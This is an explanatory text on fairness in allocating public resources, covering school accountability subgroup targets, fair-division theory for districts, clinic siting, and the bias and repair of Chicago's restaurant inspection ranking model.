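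Among schools with Black, Latino and White groups, the Black group met its target in 87% of schools, the Latino group in 90% and the White group in 83%. If these results were independent, all three groups would meet their targets in 65% of the schools, which is close to the actual figure of 69%. In 11% of the schools, only the White group missed its target, which suggests that the rule did not mainly identify schools that neglected minorities.

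Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with one group won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more, even though scores had risen slightly more in the diverse schools. Black pupils were more likely to attend schools with several groups, so a rule meant to help minority pupils directed money away from their schools. Kane and Staiger estimate that the difference in the number of groups alone made Black pupils about 5 percentage points less likely than White pupils to attend a winning school.

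Requiring every group to reach the same level, rather than make the same improvement, can cause many organisations to fail for reasons that have little to do with chance. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 usually set the starting standard at the pass rate of a school about a fifth of the way up the state's ranking. Schools' averages differ much less than pupils' scores do, so that school was not far below the state average, and the gaps between racial groups were much larger. In North Carolina, 88% of Black pupils attended schools where Black pupils' average score was below that of the school a fifth of the way up. Kane and Staiger predicted that failure rates in southern and western states with large minority populations would be two to four times the 20% expected without the group rules.

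Such a rating partly measures who attends a school, a concern that also applies to ratings without group rules. Angrist et al. (2024), in *Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality*, note that widely reported school rankings correlate strongly with schools' racial makeup and that ratings affect where families choose to live.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if the rules helped minority pupils. Kane and Staiger compared schools just above and just below the size at which a group counted separately. They found no jump at the cut-off in results for Latino pupils in Texas, or for Black or Latino pupils in California. This is fairly weak evidence against the rules, because schools near a cut-off couldn't always be sure which side they would be on and may all have felt some pressure. The data also come from state programmes, before the federal law's penalties took effect.

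### Fixes and what they hide

Under a *minimum group size*, a school is not rated on the separate results of groups with very few pupils. California counted a group if it had at least 30 pupils and made up at least 15% of the school, or if it had at least 100 pupils. In a school of 600, 89 Black pupils would be one short of counting as a group, so the school's rating would not show how they did separately. The minimum also leaves a lot of noise. With 30 pupils and a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. The cut-off can also affect a school's rating more than its teaching does. In Texas, 42% of schools that were 9% Latino earned the top rating, compared with less than 20% of those that were 10% Latino. Kane and Staiger also saw signs of Texas schools bunching just below the cut-off for Black pupils, which could mean that some schools reclassified pupils or kept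 them away from the test.

*Combined groups* bring small groups back into the rating by merging them. If 20 Black pupils have a pass rate of 50% and 40 Latino pupils have a pass rate of 80%, the merged group's rate is 70%, which hides the Black pupils' lower rate. The Fordham Institute's *How accountability metrics related to student subgroups affect teacher turnover* describes a dispute over whether these "super subgroups" satisfy the Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind. According to NEPC, an education policy centre, the newer law still requires states to measure racial and economic gaps but leaves much of the design to them.

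Researchers at Yale faced the same choice when designing a Hospital Disparity Index for Medicare, which would combine results by income, race and neighbourhood into one score. Yale CORE's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meeting* (2023) sets out two versions. If each characteristic is scored separately, a patient can be counted several times, and some groups are too small to measure. Putting everyone with any of the characteristics into one group covers more hospitals, which is why some experts on the panel preferred it. But a hospital could then treat its Black patients badly and still score well if its other disadvantaged patients did well. Some experts objected to any single score, because a hospital couldn't use it to work out where to act.

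*Pooling years* gives each group more results. With 30 pupils a year, pooling three years cuts the standard error from 7 points to about 4, though the improvement is somewhat smaller if many of the same pupils take the test each year. Pooling also reduces the effect of one-off events, which testing more pupils on the same day can't do. However, it makes the rating slower to reflect a decline. If a group's pass rate is 80% for two years and then falls to 50%, the three-year figure is 70%, and the school may still pass.

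The federal law also let states choose to fail a school only when a group was below the target by a statistically significant margin. This makes a school less likely to fail by chance, but it can leave small groups unprotected. With a target of 60% and a group of 30 students, the observed rate would have to fall below about 45% for the school to fail. A group whose true rate is 50% would trigger a failure only about three times in ten.

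Kane and Staiger suggest another option, paying a school in proportion to the pupils whose groups meet their targets. If groups that make up 75% of pupils succeed, the school gets 75% of the money. If each group has a 0.9 chance of meeting its target, every school would expect 90% of the award, however many groups it has. But a school that neglected a group making up 5% of its pupils would lose only 5% of the money.

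Kane and Staiger would rather drop the group targets. North Carolina published results for each group without setting group targets, while Texas set them, and the racial gap narrowed considerably in both states between 1992 and 2000. Evidence from two states isn't conclusive, but publishing every group's results avoids the need for a rule to combine them.

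## Dividing resources among districts and siting facilities

If North Hospital approves fewer requests because it has too few specialists, its funder could send it more specialists, but other hospitals would then get fewer. A city faces the same problem when it divides clinics, parks or repair money among its districts. It has to decide how much each district is entitled to. It also has to decide how to judge whether a district has received a fair share, because residents may disagree about what their share is worth.

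### What each district is entitled to

Suppose a city has $10 million for three districts, and measures need by the number of residents in poverty:

| District | Residents | Residents in poverty | Equal shares | Shares by population | Shares by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 50,000 | 5,000 | $3.3m | $5.0m | $2.5m |
| Centre | 30,000 | 6,000 | $3.3m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| West | 20,000 | 9,000 | $3.3m | $2.0m | $4.5m |

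Dividing the money by population gives every district $100 per resident, while dividing it by need gives every district $500 per poor resident. West gets more than twice as much when the money is divided by need.

The choice depends partly on what the city is dividing. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) distinguishes goods that a whole group shares from goods that the group distributes among its members. All of East's residents can use the same park, at least until it gets crowded, so East's size is only a weak reason to give it more parks. But each vaccine dose goes to only one resident, so if each district got the same number, West would have 2.5 times as many doses per resident as East.

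Entitlements can also come from ownership or payment. *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, 2015) gives the example of siblings who each inherit an equal share of an estate, however large their own families are. Families who buy a holiday flat together would instead divide the year according to how much each paid.

Dividing resources by need is only as fair as the measure of need. Suppose a government uses past revenue as that measure when it divides $40 million of epidemic relief between two hospitals. Each has 500 epidemic patients, but one hospital earned three times as much as the other because more of its patients have private insurance. The richer hospital therefore gets $60,000 per epidemic patient, and the poorer one gets $20,000. If group P makes up 20% of these patients at the richer hospital and 80% at the poorer one, and group Q makes up the rest, the composition-weighted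 average is $28,000 per patient for P and $52,000 for Q. The formula produces this gap even though it doesn't use patients' group membership.

Another weakness of an index that combines several measures is that the ranking can depend on the formula used. Suppose one area scores 9 out of 10 for pollution and 3 for poverty, while another scores 5.5 for both. Adding the scores puts the first area ahead by 12 to 11, but multiplying them puts the second ahead by about 30 to 27. If only the top-ranked areas get money, a city should try several reasonable formulas and publish a list of the areas whose eligibility changes.

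### Dividing things that can't be split

A city can divide money in any proportion it likes, but it can't give a district 0.7 of a clinic. The usual standard when everyone has an equal claim is *envy-freeness*, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, extend it to unequal claims. Let wᵢ be district i's weight, Aᵢ its share, and vᵢ(A) the value that district i places on a set of items A. *Weighted envy-freeness* requires that, for every pair of districts i and j,

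vᵢ(Aᵢ) / wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) / wⱼ

A district's weight can be based on population, need or money paid. If all the items are alike and one district has three times the weight of another, it should get three times as many.

A party can have weighted envy toward another without wanting to swap shares. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two parties with weights of 3 and 1 who divide three identical items. If the party with weight 3 gets two items, it has weighted envy because it receives fewer items per unit of weight (2/3) than the other party (1/1), but it would not trade its two items for the other's one. A standard method for equal claims, which lets parties exchange shares until the envy disappears, therefore fails when claims are unequal.

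If two districts both want a single clinic, any allocation will leave one of them with weighted envy. Researchers therefore settle for weighted envy-freeness *up to one item*, which allows a district to envy another only if removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that such an allocation always exists if the value of a set of items is the sum of their separate values. The districts can reach one by taking turns choosing items, with each turn going to the district that has made the fewest choices relative to its weight.

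This relaxation can be very generous to small districts. Suppose a city must divide two identical clinics between a district of 1,000 people and a district of 100,000. If the large district gets both, it still has one when the analyst ignores the other, and the small district has none. The small district's envy is tiny but not zero, so the allocation passes only if each district gets one clinic. Chakraborty and colleagues recognise that the test can be too demanding when weights differ greatly. Their weaker version also accepts an allocation if giving the envious district a copy of one of the other's items would remove the envy. Under that version, the large district could have both clinics.

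*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) defines a range of versions, one for each x from 0 to 1. The analyst subtracts a fraction x of one item's value from the other district's share and adds the remaining 1 − x to the envious district's own share. For every x, at least one allocation passes, but the choice of x can change who gets what. In the clinic example, both clinics must go to the large district if x is below about 0.99, and each district must get one if x is higher. A city that promises fairness "up to one item" should say which version it means.

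Weights also make exact fairness harder to achieve. Liu and Xiao (2025) note in *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited* that, in experiments, requiring weighted envy-freeness greatly reduced the chance that a fair allocation existed. They propose an alternative that can be satisfied more often.

### When the residents of a district disagree

Chakraborty and colleagues give each group a single set of values, as if its members all agreed. In practice, some residents might want new books for the library while others want fitness equipment in the park, an example from Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups*. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan define three ways to judge a group's share. If the group is entitled to a fraction t of the total,

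- *average fairness* requires that the members' average valuation of their group's share be at least t of the total value;
- *unanimous fairness* requires that every member value the share at t or more;
- *democratic fairness* requires that at least a set fraction h of each group's members do so.

In one example, two families of three divide a strip of land made up of four parts. The families have equal claims and everyone values the whole strip at 96, so a fair share is worth at least 48.

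| Family 1 gets | Family 2 gets | Family 1's valuations | Family 2's valuations | Standards met, with h at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 3 and 4 | 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 90 | All three |
| Part 1 | Parts 2, 3 and 4 | 60, 50, 10 | 93, 93, 93 | Democratic |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Part 4 | 93, 93, 93 | 30, 30, 90 | Average |

Part 4 passes the test of average fairness for family 2 because one member values it at 90, although the other two consider it worth much less than half. Adding up valuations like this makes sense only if they share a scale, such as money. Democratic fairness doesn't need a common scale, but it doesn't account for how badly the losers do. The third member of family 1 counts as one dissatisfied person whether part 1 is worth 10 or 47 to them.

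The dissatisfied residents may also belong to the same group in every district. If group P makes up 40% of every district and its members want different things from everyone else, a division could satisfy 60% of each district's residents but nobody in P. A city can check for this by calculating the satisfied fraction for each demographic group, but the guarantees that follow don't cover this stricter test.

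### What a city can guarantee with land or time

A city can divide land, or the hours at a sports hall, at any point. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan prove that such resources can always be divided so that every resident considers their district's share fair, but the division may need as many separate pieces as there are people. Splitting a resource that finely defeats the purpose of giving each district a share to use together.

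Democratic fairness is much easier to achieve for two groups. Each can get one unbroken piece that at least half of its members consider fair. A knife moves across the land from left to right and stops as soon as half the members of either group think the land to its left is worth at least half of the total. That group gets the left-hand piece, and the other group gets the right-hand piece. Until the knife stopped, more than half of the other group's members thought the left-hand piece was worth less than half, so they consider the right-hand piece fair.

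The same method works for k groups with equal claims, but it guarantees the approval of only 1/k of each group. Asking for more can break up the land. With n people in k groups of equal size, satisfying a fraction h of every group may take at least

n × (hk − 1) / (k − 1)

pieces. For three districts of 10,000 people each, winning over half of every district could therefore take 7,500 pieces. This is a worst case, in which neighbouring strips of land matter to people from different districts. If residents mostly want the land near their homes, far fewer pieces may be enough.

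### What a city can guarantee with whole items

When items can't be split, it can be impossible to satisfy every member of even very small groups. Kyropoulou, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation*, give an example that works with two districts of three residents each. Suppose a city is allocating a library, a playground and a pool. Each resident wants two of the three, and no two residents of the same district want the same pair. One district must get at most one facility, say the pool. Its resident who wants the library and the playground then gets neither, while the other district gets both. That resident would still be envious if the other district had one fewer of them, so no allocation is envy-free up to one item for every resident.

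Kyropoulou and colleagues studied two groups whose members either want an item or don't, and worked out exactly which group sizes guarantee an allocation that satisfies everyone up to one item. Such an allocation always exists for groups of five and one, or three and two. It may not exist for groups of six and one, four and two, or three and three, or for any larger groups. Even ignoring two items is not always enough. The same argument shows this for two districts dividing five items, when each district has ten residents who each want a different set of three.

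Manurangsi and Suksompong show that a city serving n people, divided into groups in any way, can always find an allocation in which everyone's envy would vanish after ignoring a number of items proportional to √n. When the number of groups is fixed, no general guarantee can grow more slowly than √n. Even when an envy-free allocation exists, finding an allocation much better than the general guarantee is computationally hard. Manurangsi and Meka (2025) later proved in *Tight Lower Bound for Multicolor Discrepancy* that, for any number of groups, the number of ignored items may have to grow at least as fast as the square root of the largest group's size.

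That result left open whether many small groups would be easier to satisfy. *Bad News for Couples* (Dupré la Tour, 2026) shows that they are not, even if every group is a couple. In the proof, each partner wants exactly the items that the other doesn't. If a couple's share contains too many of one partner's items, it contains too few of the other's, and the other partner envies another couple. Each partner's items must therefore be spread almost evenly across all the shares. The city has to do this for every couple at once, which is sometimes impossible when there are many couples.

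These results describe how envy grows as populations do, and they say less about any particular city. Dupré la Tour's proof gives an explicit minimum for n people in k groups. In the worst case, the number of ignored items must be at least

√((n − k)/2 − 1) / 96

For a million residents in ten districts, this comes to 8 items. Manurangsi and Suksompong's guarantee is on the order of √1,000,000, or 1,000 items. If the city has only 200 items to allocate, any allocation meets that guarantee, because ignoring all 200 items removes all envy.

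*Proportionality*, a weaker standard, allows a somewhat better guarantee. It requires only that all residents value their own district's share at 1/k of the total or more, however much another district has. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Proportional Group Fair Divisions and One-Sided Discrepancy* (Shekhovtsov, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of items to ignore grows roughly with the square root of the average group size, n/k. The previous upper bound depended on the size of the largest group. Proportionality is therefore easier to achieve than earlier work suggested when there is one very large district among many small ones.

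Preferences in a real city are unlikely to be as awkward as those in the proofs. If researchers draw each person's values at random, an envy-free allocation becomes very likely once there are enough items. *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* (2025) noted that such work on groups had assumed equal entitlements. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) drops that assumption, so it handles both unequal claims and disagreement within groups. Its method also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. But the number of items has to grow slightly faster than the square of the largest group's size. That square is a million for a district of 1,000 people, so the result is more useful for small teams than for districts.

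### Satisfying some of the residents

Democratic fairness avoids these large numbers. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2017), in *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, prove that a city with two districts can always find an allocation that at least half the residents of each consider envy-free up to one item. The method is simple enough to use at a public meeting:

1. Put the items in a line and add them to a pile one at a time.
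2. Stop as soon as at least half the residents of either district would accept the pile, ignoring one of the remaining items.
3. Give that district the pile and give the other district everything else.

More than half of the other district's residents would have rejected the pile as it was before the last item was added. They valued that smaller pile at less than the remaining items, even after ignoring any one of those. Ignoring the item that was added last leaves exactly the share they receive, so they value the smaller pile at less than their own share. Their envy therefore vanishes once they ignore that item in the final pile.

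With two districts, no method can guarantee to satisfy more than half of the residents in each, even if residents ignore any fixed number of items. With k districts the limit is 1/k, so a city with ten districts can be sure of satisfying only 10% of the residents in each. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong prove that an allocation reaching this limit exists if residents ignore two items, although finding it may take a very long time.

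A city dividing items between two districts can give at least 78% of the residents of each a share that they value at least as much as their third-favourite item. If the city lowers the standard to their fifth-favourite item, the figure rises to 94%. The districts take turns to choose an item, and residents vote on each of their district's choices. A resident's vote counts for more when they want fewer of the remaining items. For example, the vote of someone who has nothing yet is worth 0.5 if they want only one of the remaining items and 0.125 if they want three. This weighting stops a majority from winning every round.

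### Where to put a clinic

When a city builds one clinic for everybody, people's shares differ only in how far they must travel. Suppose 900 members of P and 100 members of Q live in an area with three possible sites. The next table gives travel times in minutes and three ways of summarising them.

| Site | P's time | Q's time | Mean over residents | Worst-off group | Population-weighted 3-norm |
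|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 13.0 | 40 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 28 | 15.4 | 28 | 16.7 |

Lower is better in every column. Minimizing the mean travel time, which is equivalent to minimizing the total, selects site 1, where Q's residents travel four times as long as P's. The worst-off rule selects site 2, which reduces the total travel time of Q's residents by 2,000 minutes per round of visits but increases that of P's residents by 9,000. The rule would still select site 2 if Q had only one member.

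The last column is a compromise between the two. A *p-norm*, weighted by population, is

(Σ share of residents × timeᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the p-norm used here is the mean of the groups' travel times, and as p rises it approaches the time of the worst-off group. A higher p gives more weight to long journeys. When p = 2, adding a minute to a 40-minute journey counts four times as much as adding a minute to a 10-minute journey. When p = 3, it counts 16 times as much, because the weight grows with the square of the time. Site 3 has the lowest 3-norm.

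Any particular p is hard to justify as fair. *Fairly Extreme* (2023), which uses p-norms to spread power outages more evenly, calls it an open question why values between 1 and infinity capture fairness at all. An official could ask residents whether the factor of 16 seems reasonable, since a factor is easier to discuss than an exponent.

The choice of weights can matter even more than p. If P and Q count equally despite their different sizes, site 2 wins for every p, because it already has the lowest mean of the two groups' times. If the calculation uses each group's total travel time, site 1 wins for every p. P has so many members that its total is always larger, so even the worst-off rule favours P. A city that says it minimises "the travel of the worst-off group" should specify that it means time per person.

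As with waiting times, a group's average travel time can hide very long journeys by some of its members. Applying the p-norm to each resident's travel time would detect these journeys but would no longer show how each group fares, so both measures are worth reporting.

### Avoiding the choice of p

*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) proposes a method for producing a *portfolio*, a small set of solutions that includes a nearly optimal one for each value of p under consideration. Officials can then debate a few actual maps without first agreeing on p.

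For the clinic, the portfolio is easy to find. With population weights, site 1 is best up to a p of about 2.1, site 3 from there to about 6.6, and site 2 above that. Two people who prefer p = 3 and p = 5 would therefore both choose site 3. If the city will accept a solution up to 40% worse than the best one, site 3 is acceptable for every p.

The same work applies portfolios to pharmacies, whose closures have left some US neighbourhoods without one nearby. A pharmacy in such a neighbourhood may lose money, so a plan based only on distance could recommend pharmacies that would soon close. The model therefore includes the revenue from each customer and the running costs of each site, and uses profits from some pharmacies to cover losses at others. For example, if two pharmacies earn profits of $300,000 and $100,000, and a third loses $150,000, keeping all three open takes 37.5% of the profits.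 The planner sets the maximum subsidy. Someone still has to make the profitable pharmacies pay it, which is easier if one company or a public body owns them all.

### Drawing the districts themselves

A city can also reduce unfairness between districts by making their populations more alike. If every district has the same share of P, no division of items among districts can favour one group by giving more to districts where it is overrepresented, although the groups may still value or use the same items differently. One approach is *fair clustering*, which groups people or places by similarity or distance while aiming to give every cluster the same demographic mix as the whole population.

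Strict limits on each cluster's mix can produce districts that sprawl across the map. *Attraction-Repulsion clustering with applications to fairness* takes a gentler approach by changing the distances before forming the clusters. In one version, each place has a label s of 1 or −1 for its group, and the adjusted squared distance between two places is

distance² + c × (1 + s₁s₂)

This adds 2c when the labels match and nothing when they differ. Suppose a school is 3 km from another with the same label and 3.5 km from one with a different label. The squared distances are 9 and 12.25. With c = 2 they become 13 and 12.25, so the more distant school now counts as nearer and is more likely to join the same district. A larger c makes districts more mixed but less compact. The labels don't have to be whole numbers, so a school's actual composition can replace them.

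The researchers applied this approach to New Jersey schools, using federal data from 2015–16, and got more mixed districts than clustering by geography alone. They present this only as an improvement over geographic clustering, since the method doesn't guarantee any particular mix.

A balanced mix of users also doesn't show how far people travel. In the clinic example, all 1,000 residents use the same clinic, so its users are 90% P and 10% Q wherever the city builds it. The three sites would therefore be equally fair under fair clustering, although Q's journey is twice as long to site 1 as to site 2.

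## Making a decision rule fairer: restaurant inspections in Chicago

Inspectors' time is another scarce resource that a city divides among its districts. Chicago has about three dozen food inspectors for more than 15,000 establishments. In 2015 its health department began using a model to rank routine inspections by the risk of a critical violation, so that inspectors could visit the riskiest restaurants first. The city published the model's code and data, which let outside researchers check who gained from the ranking and try to make it fairer.

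### A week sooner, in a simulation

The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the odds of a critical violation. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) lists its 16 inputs. Ten describe the restaurant and its surroundings, including past violations, the time since the last inspection, alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's temperature and nearby burglaries. The other six identify the group of inspectors. City staff fitted the weights to 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014.

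The researchers then tested the model on 1,637 inspections that had been made in the usual order in September and October 2014. They reassigned the dates so that the restaurants with the highest predicted risk came first, but kept each visit's inspector and result and the number of visits per day. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors had found 141 of the 258 restaurants with critical violations (55%) in the first half of the work. Using the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%), and they would have found violations about 7.4 days sooner on average.

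The gains varied widely between restaurants, with a standard deviation of 25 days. If they followed a bell curve, the model would have delayed the discovery of almost 40% of the violations. The simulation also assumes that a violation found on 20 October was already there on 5 September. Kannan and colleagues question this because violations involving food temperature were more common in warm months, even within the same restaurant chains.

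### Which parts of the city gained

Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation for 16 separate 60-day periods and compared nine regions of the city. For each region, they calculated the average time until an inspection (demographic parity) and the average time until inspectors found a critical violation (equal opportunity).

Under the usual order, inspectors found violations at about the same time in every region. The model's order led to earlier detection than the city's average in four regions and later detection in five, two of them by at least 10 days. If the model brings the average forward by about 7 days, violations in a region 10 days behind that average are found about 3 days later than they would be without the model. Berger-Wolf and colleagues confirm that several regions had their violations found later than under the usual order.

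The average date of all inspections shifted in much the same way as the average date of inspections that found violations. The favoured regions therefore gained largely because the model scheduled all their restaurants earlier, whether or not they had violations. The number of inspections per day was fixed, so other regions' inspections happened later.

### How inspectors shaped the ranking

To protect inspectors' privacy, the city had sorted them into six groups named after its train lines. The groups differ enormously in how often they cite critical violations:

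| Inspector group | Visits with a critical violation | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.8% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 25.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 13.8% | 0.202 |
| Green | 9.7% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 5.9% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 2.5% | −1.306 |

A past critical or serious violation adds less than 0.43 to a restaurant's score, so the inspector group can easily outweigh the restaurant's own record. If two restaurants are alike except that the first has a clean record and a Purple inspector, while the second has a Brown inspector and had both a critical and a serious violation at its last visit, the model gives the first about eight times the second's odds of a critical violation.

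The sources disagree about which inspector the model uses. The City of Chicago lists "inspector assigned" as an input, and Singh and colleagues likewise treat it as the inspector making the visit. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the inspector who made the previous visit. Either way, a restaurant's place in the queue depends on something its owner can't control. In the two-month test, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to Purple inspectors among the first 234 visits, although 56 of those restaurants had no critical violation.

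This became a regional problem because the groups worked in different places. Purple inspectors made 98% of their visits in three regions (Central, North and Far North) and none in the Northwest, Southwest or Far Southeast. The next table uses Singh and colleagues' counts for each region. The last column shows how often inspectors would cite violations if only the group making the visit mattered, calculated by multiplying each group's number of visits by its citation rate.

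| Region | Visits by Purple or Blue | Visits by Brown | Expected citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 46% | 2% | 17.9% |
| Far North | 38% | 8% | 17.6% |
| South | 35% | 5% | 16.1% |
| Far Southeast | 22% | 3% | 15.7% |
| Central | 22% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Far Southwest | 18% | 35% | 11.5% |
| Southwest | 7% | 27% | 11.2% |
| West | 12% | 14% | 10.1% |
| Northwest | 5% | 30% | 8.5% |

The last four regions are the ones Singh and colleagues name as disadvantaged under the model. The mix of inspectors therefore predicts which regions fell furthest behind, without any information about the kitchens there.

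It could also account for part of the model's apparent speed. Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 equally clean restaurants over 60 days. The strict one cites 40 of them and the lenient one cites 2. If both spread their visits evenly, they find the average violation on day 30. If the strict inspector's visits all come first, that average falls to about day 16. The schedule looks two weeks faster, but it uses no information about which kitchens are dirty. It also requires the strict inspector to do 60 days of work in 30 while the lenient one waits.

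### Restaurants visited by different inspectors

Singh and colleagues checked whether Purple inspectors were simply assigned to dirtier restaurants by looking at restaurants that inspectors from different groups had visited, which were a majority of the total. For each pair of groups, they looked at cases where one group's visit followed the other's and counted how often only one of the two inspectors found a critical violation. When only one of a Purple and a Brown inspector found a violation, it was much more likely to be the Purple inspector, regardless of who visited first.

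If owners cleaned up after a first inspection, the second inspector would tend to find fewer violations, whichever group they belonged to. Instead, the group with the higher citation rate tended to find more, whether it inspected first or second. The restaurants in this comparison were also typical. Purple inspectors cited 40.2% of them and Brown inspectors 2.5%, almost the same as each group's overall rate.

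This is good evidence that the inspectors cause most of the difference. Direct comparisons between Purple and Brown must come from a few parts of the city, since only 325 of Brown's 2,015 visits were in the three regions where Purple mainly works. But the other groups overlap more, and the pattern holds across all six. The comparison can't show whether Purple inspectors cite too many violations or Brown inspectors too few.

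### Retraining the model

Singh and colleagues tried six repairs. The first four retrain the model, and the other two keep the original and change how the department uses it.

The simplest repair is to remove the six inspector inputs and refit the model. This narrowed the differences between inspector groups, but Purple's visits still came earliest and Brown's latest, and there was no clear improvement for regions. Singh and colleagues think the remaining inputs act as substitutes for the removed ones. Past violations are a likely example, because a restaurant is far more likely to have one on record if a strict inspector visited last time. If inspectors tend to return to the same areas, that record also helps predict who will visit next.

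A method by Zafar and colleagues is designed to block such substitutes. A logistic regression has a boundary between cases it predicts as violations and cases it predicts as clean. The method limits the covariance between a restaurant's distance from that boundary and its inspector group:

|Cov(inspector group, distance from the boundary)| ≤ c

It can handle all six groups at once, and a smaller c allows less dependence. Singh and colleagues tried five values and kept 0.001, which gave the fairest results. With that value, Brown's detection times were almost equal to the average. The four disadvantaged regions improved considerably, while North and Far North became slightly slower than average, but substantial differences between regions remained.

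A method by Rezaei and colleagues can aim for equal opportunity directly, but it accepts only two groups, so Singh and colleagues combined Purple, Blue and Orange into one group and Green, Yellow and Brown into another. The results were less fair to the six inspector groups than with Zafar's method, though the difference was smaller for regions. Combining groups probably contributed. Orange's citation rate is only 4 points above Green's and 27 points below Purple's, yet Orange is grouped with Purple. The method doesn't prevent the model from delaying Orange's visits to make room for Purple's. It also tries to be fair across a range of possible data, in case the training data differ somewhat from the cases the model is later used on. This makes fairness on the actual data harder to achieve.

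The fourth method, by Krishnaswamy and colleagues, doesn't require the groups to be specified. It builds a weighted collection of models and guarantees every possible group a benefit in proportion to what the best model for that group alone could achieve. Singh and colleagues ranked the restaurants by adding up the weights of the models that predicted a violation at each one. The results were about as fair as with Zafar's method, but still much less even than with the usual order.

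### Changing how the department uses the model

The fifth repair keeps the original weights but sets the inspector inputs to zero when predicting risk. The department can then rank restaurants before assigning inspectors. This resembles the remedy that Ho and Altenburger tested for biased reviews. Including the inspector inputs during fitting makes the other inputs less likely to act as proxies for them. Purple was still the most favoured group and Brown the least, and the results were similar to those of the Krishnaswamy method.

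The sixth repair gives each inspector group the same time slots as in the usual order, and uses the model only to decide which of the group's restaurants goes in each slot. This invented example has six visits, with the predicted risk beside each inspector group:

| Slot | Usual order | Model's order | Order within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple, 30% | Purple, 50% | Purple, 50% |
| 2 | Brown, 2% | Purple, 40% | Brown, 6% |
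| 3 | Purple, 50% | Purple, 30% | Purple, 40% |
| 4 | Brown, 6% | Brown, 6% | Brown, 2% |
| 5 | Purple, 40% | Brown, 2% | Purple, 30% |
| 6 | Brown, 1% | Brown, 1% | Brown, 1% |

In the model's order, Purple's average slot is 2 and Brown's is 5. Reordering within groups keeps the averages at 3 and 4, as in the usual order, but moves each group's riskiest restaurants forward.

In Chicago this made the difference between Purple and Brown negligible and closed the gap between the North and Northwest regions. Singh and colleagues had intended to reorder each inspector's list, but the public data identify only the group. The method does not guarantee equality between regions, because one group covers several regions and the model can still favour some of them within the group's slots. A department that cared only about regions could instead give each region fixed slots, which would keep that region's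 average inspection date unchanged, but none of the six repairs does this.

### Speed against fairness

To compare the schedules, Singh and colleagues calculated two numbers for each. Speed is μ, the average time to find a critical violation. Unfairness is the average over groups of

|μₐ − μ|

where μₐ is the average time for group a. They did this once with inspector groups and once with regions.

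The usual order was the fairest schedule but also the slowest. The original model gave the fastest schedule, which was the least fair to inspector groups. Some schedules in between are on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other schedule, or mixture of schedules, is faster without being less fair, or fairer without being slower. Both ways of changing how the model was used were on or near the frontier for inspector groups and for regions. Some of the retrained models came close to it for inspector groups, but all were far from it for regions. A department could therefore have had a schedule that was about as fast as those from the retrained models but fairer to the regions.

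One reason is that the retraining methods are designed to make yes-or-no predictions fair, while the department needs to rank restaurants. Two restaurants can both be predicted to have a violation and still be 200 places apart in the queue. Reordering within groups controls the queue directly. It also keeps all the information in the original model, since the inspector's strictness can't affect the order when every restaurant on the list has an inspector from the same group.

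The two changes to how the model is used are also more practical. If all of Purple's visits come first, the other inspectors have nothing to do at the start of the period and Purple's inspectors have nothing to do at the end. Hiding the inspector lets a manager assign visits to whoever is free, while reordering within groups keeps each group's daily workload the same. Neither accounts for travel time, so even their gains could shrink in practice.

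Neither repair is clearly better, and the measure of unfairness leaves out information that might help a department choose between them. It gives the Far Southeast, with 716 inspections in the data, the same weight as Central, with 3,489, and it doesn't show which regions are behind.

### The results by race and income

Singh and colleagues expected the regional gaps to produce racial gaps too, because Chicago is highly segregated. They calculated averages for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic residents, weighted by the racial composition of each area. The model seemed to favour areas with many White and Black residents and to delay mostly Hispanic ones, but these differences were much smaller than those between regions. The researchers called this "essentially a null result".

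The results by income were similar. The model's schedule was worst for people with incomes below $15,000 and improved with each higher bracket, up to those above $90,000, but the standard errors were too large to support a conclusion. The schedule also seemed to favour the most expensive restaurants, as measured by Yelp price level, but these accounted for only 92 of almost 19,000 inspections. About a third of inspections had no price data.

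The racial gap can be small even if the regional gaps are large, since each region contains people from several groups. Segregation between neighbourhoods doesn't help the analyst much if an inspector group's territory covers different kinds of neighbourhoods. The strictest inspectors also made frequent visits to both the mostly White North and the mostly Black South, which would keep the gap between White and Black diners small.

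The least convincing explanation is Singh and colleagues' suggestion that their census areas were too large, because they used block groups, which are smaller than the tracts that many studies use. A more serious problem is that a restaurant's customers may not live nearby. Almost a fifth of the inspections were in Central, where many diners work or visit but live elsewhere.

That kind of error can also exaggerate a gap. If half of every restaurant's diners are typical locals and the other half are a cross-section of the city, the true racial gap is half of what the census data suggest. The error hides a gap when restaurants in the same area attract different groups, since this analysis gives a taqueria and a steakhouse on the same block the same racial mix. The census figures are also from 2014–2018, while the inspections took place between 2011 and 2014, so some areas may have changed.

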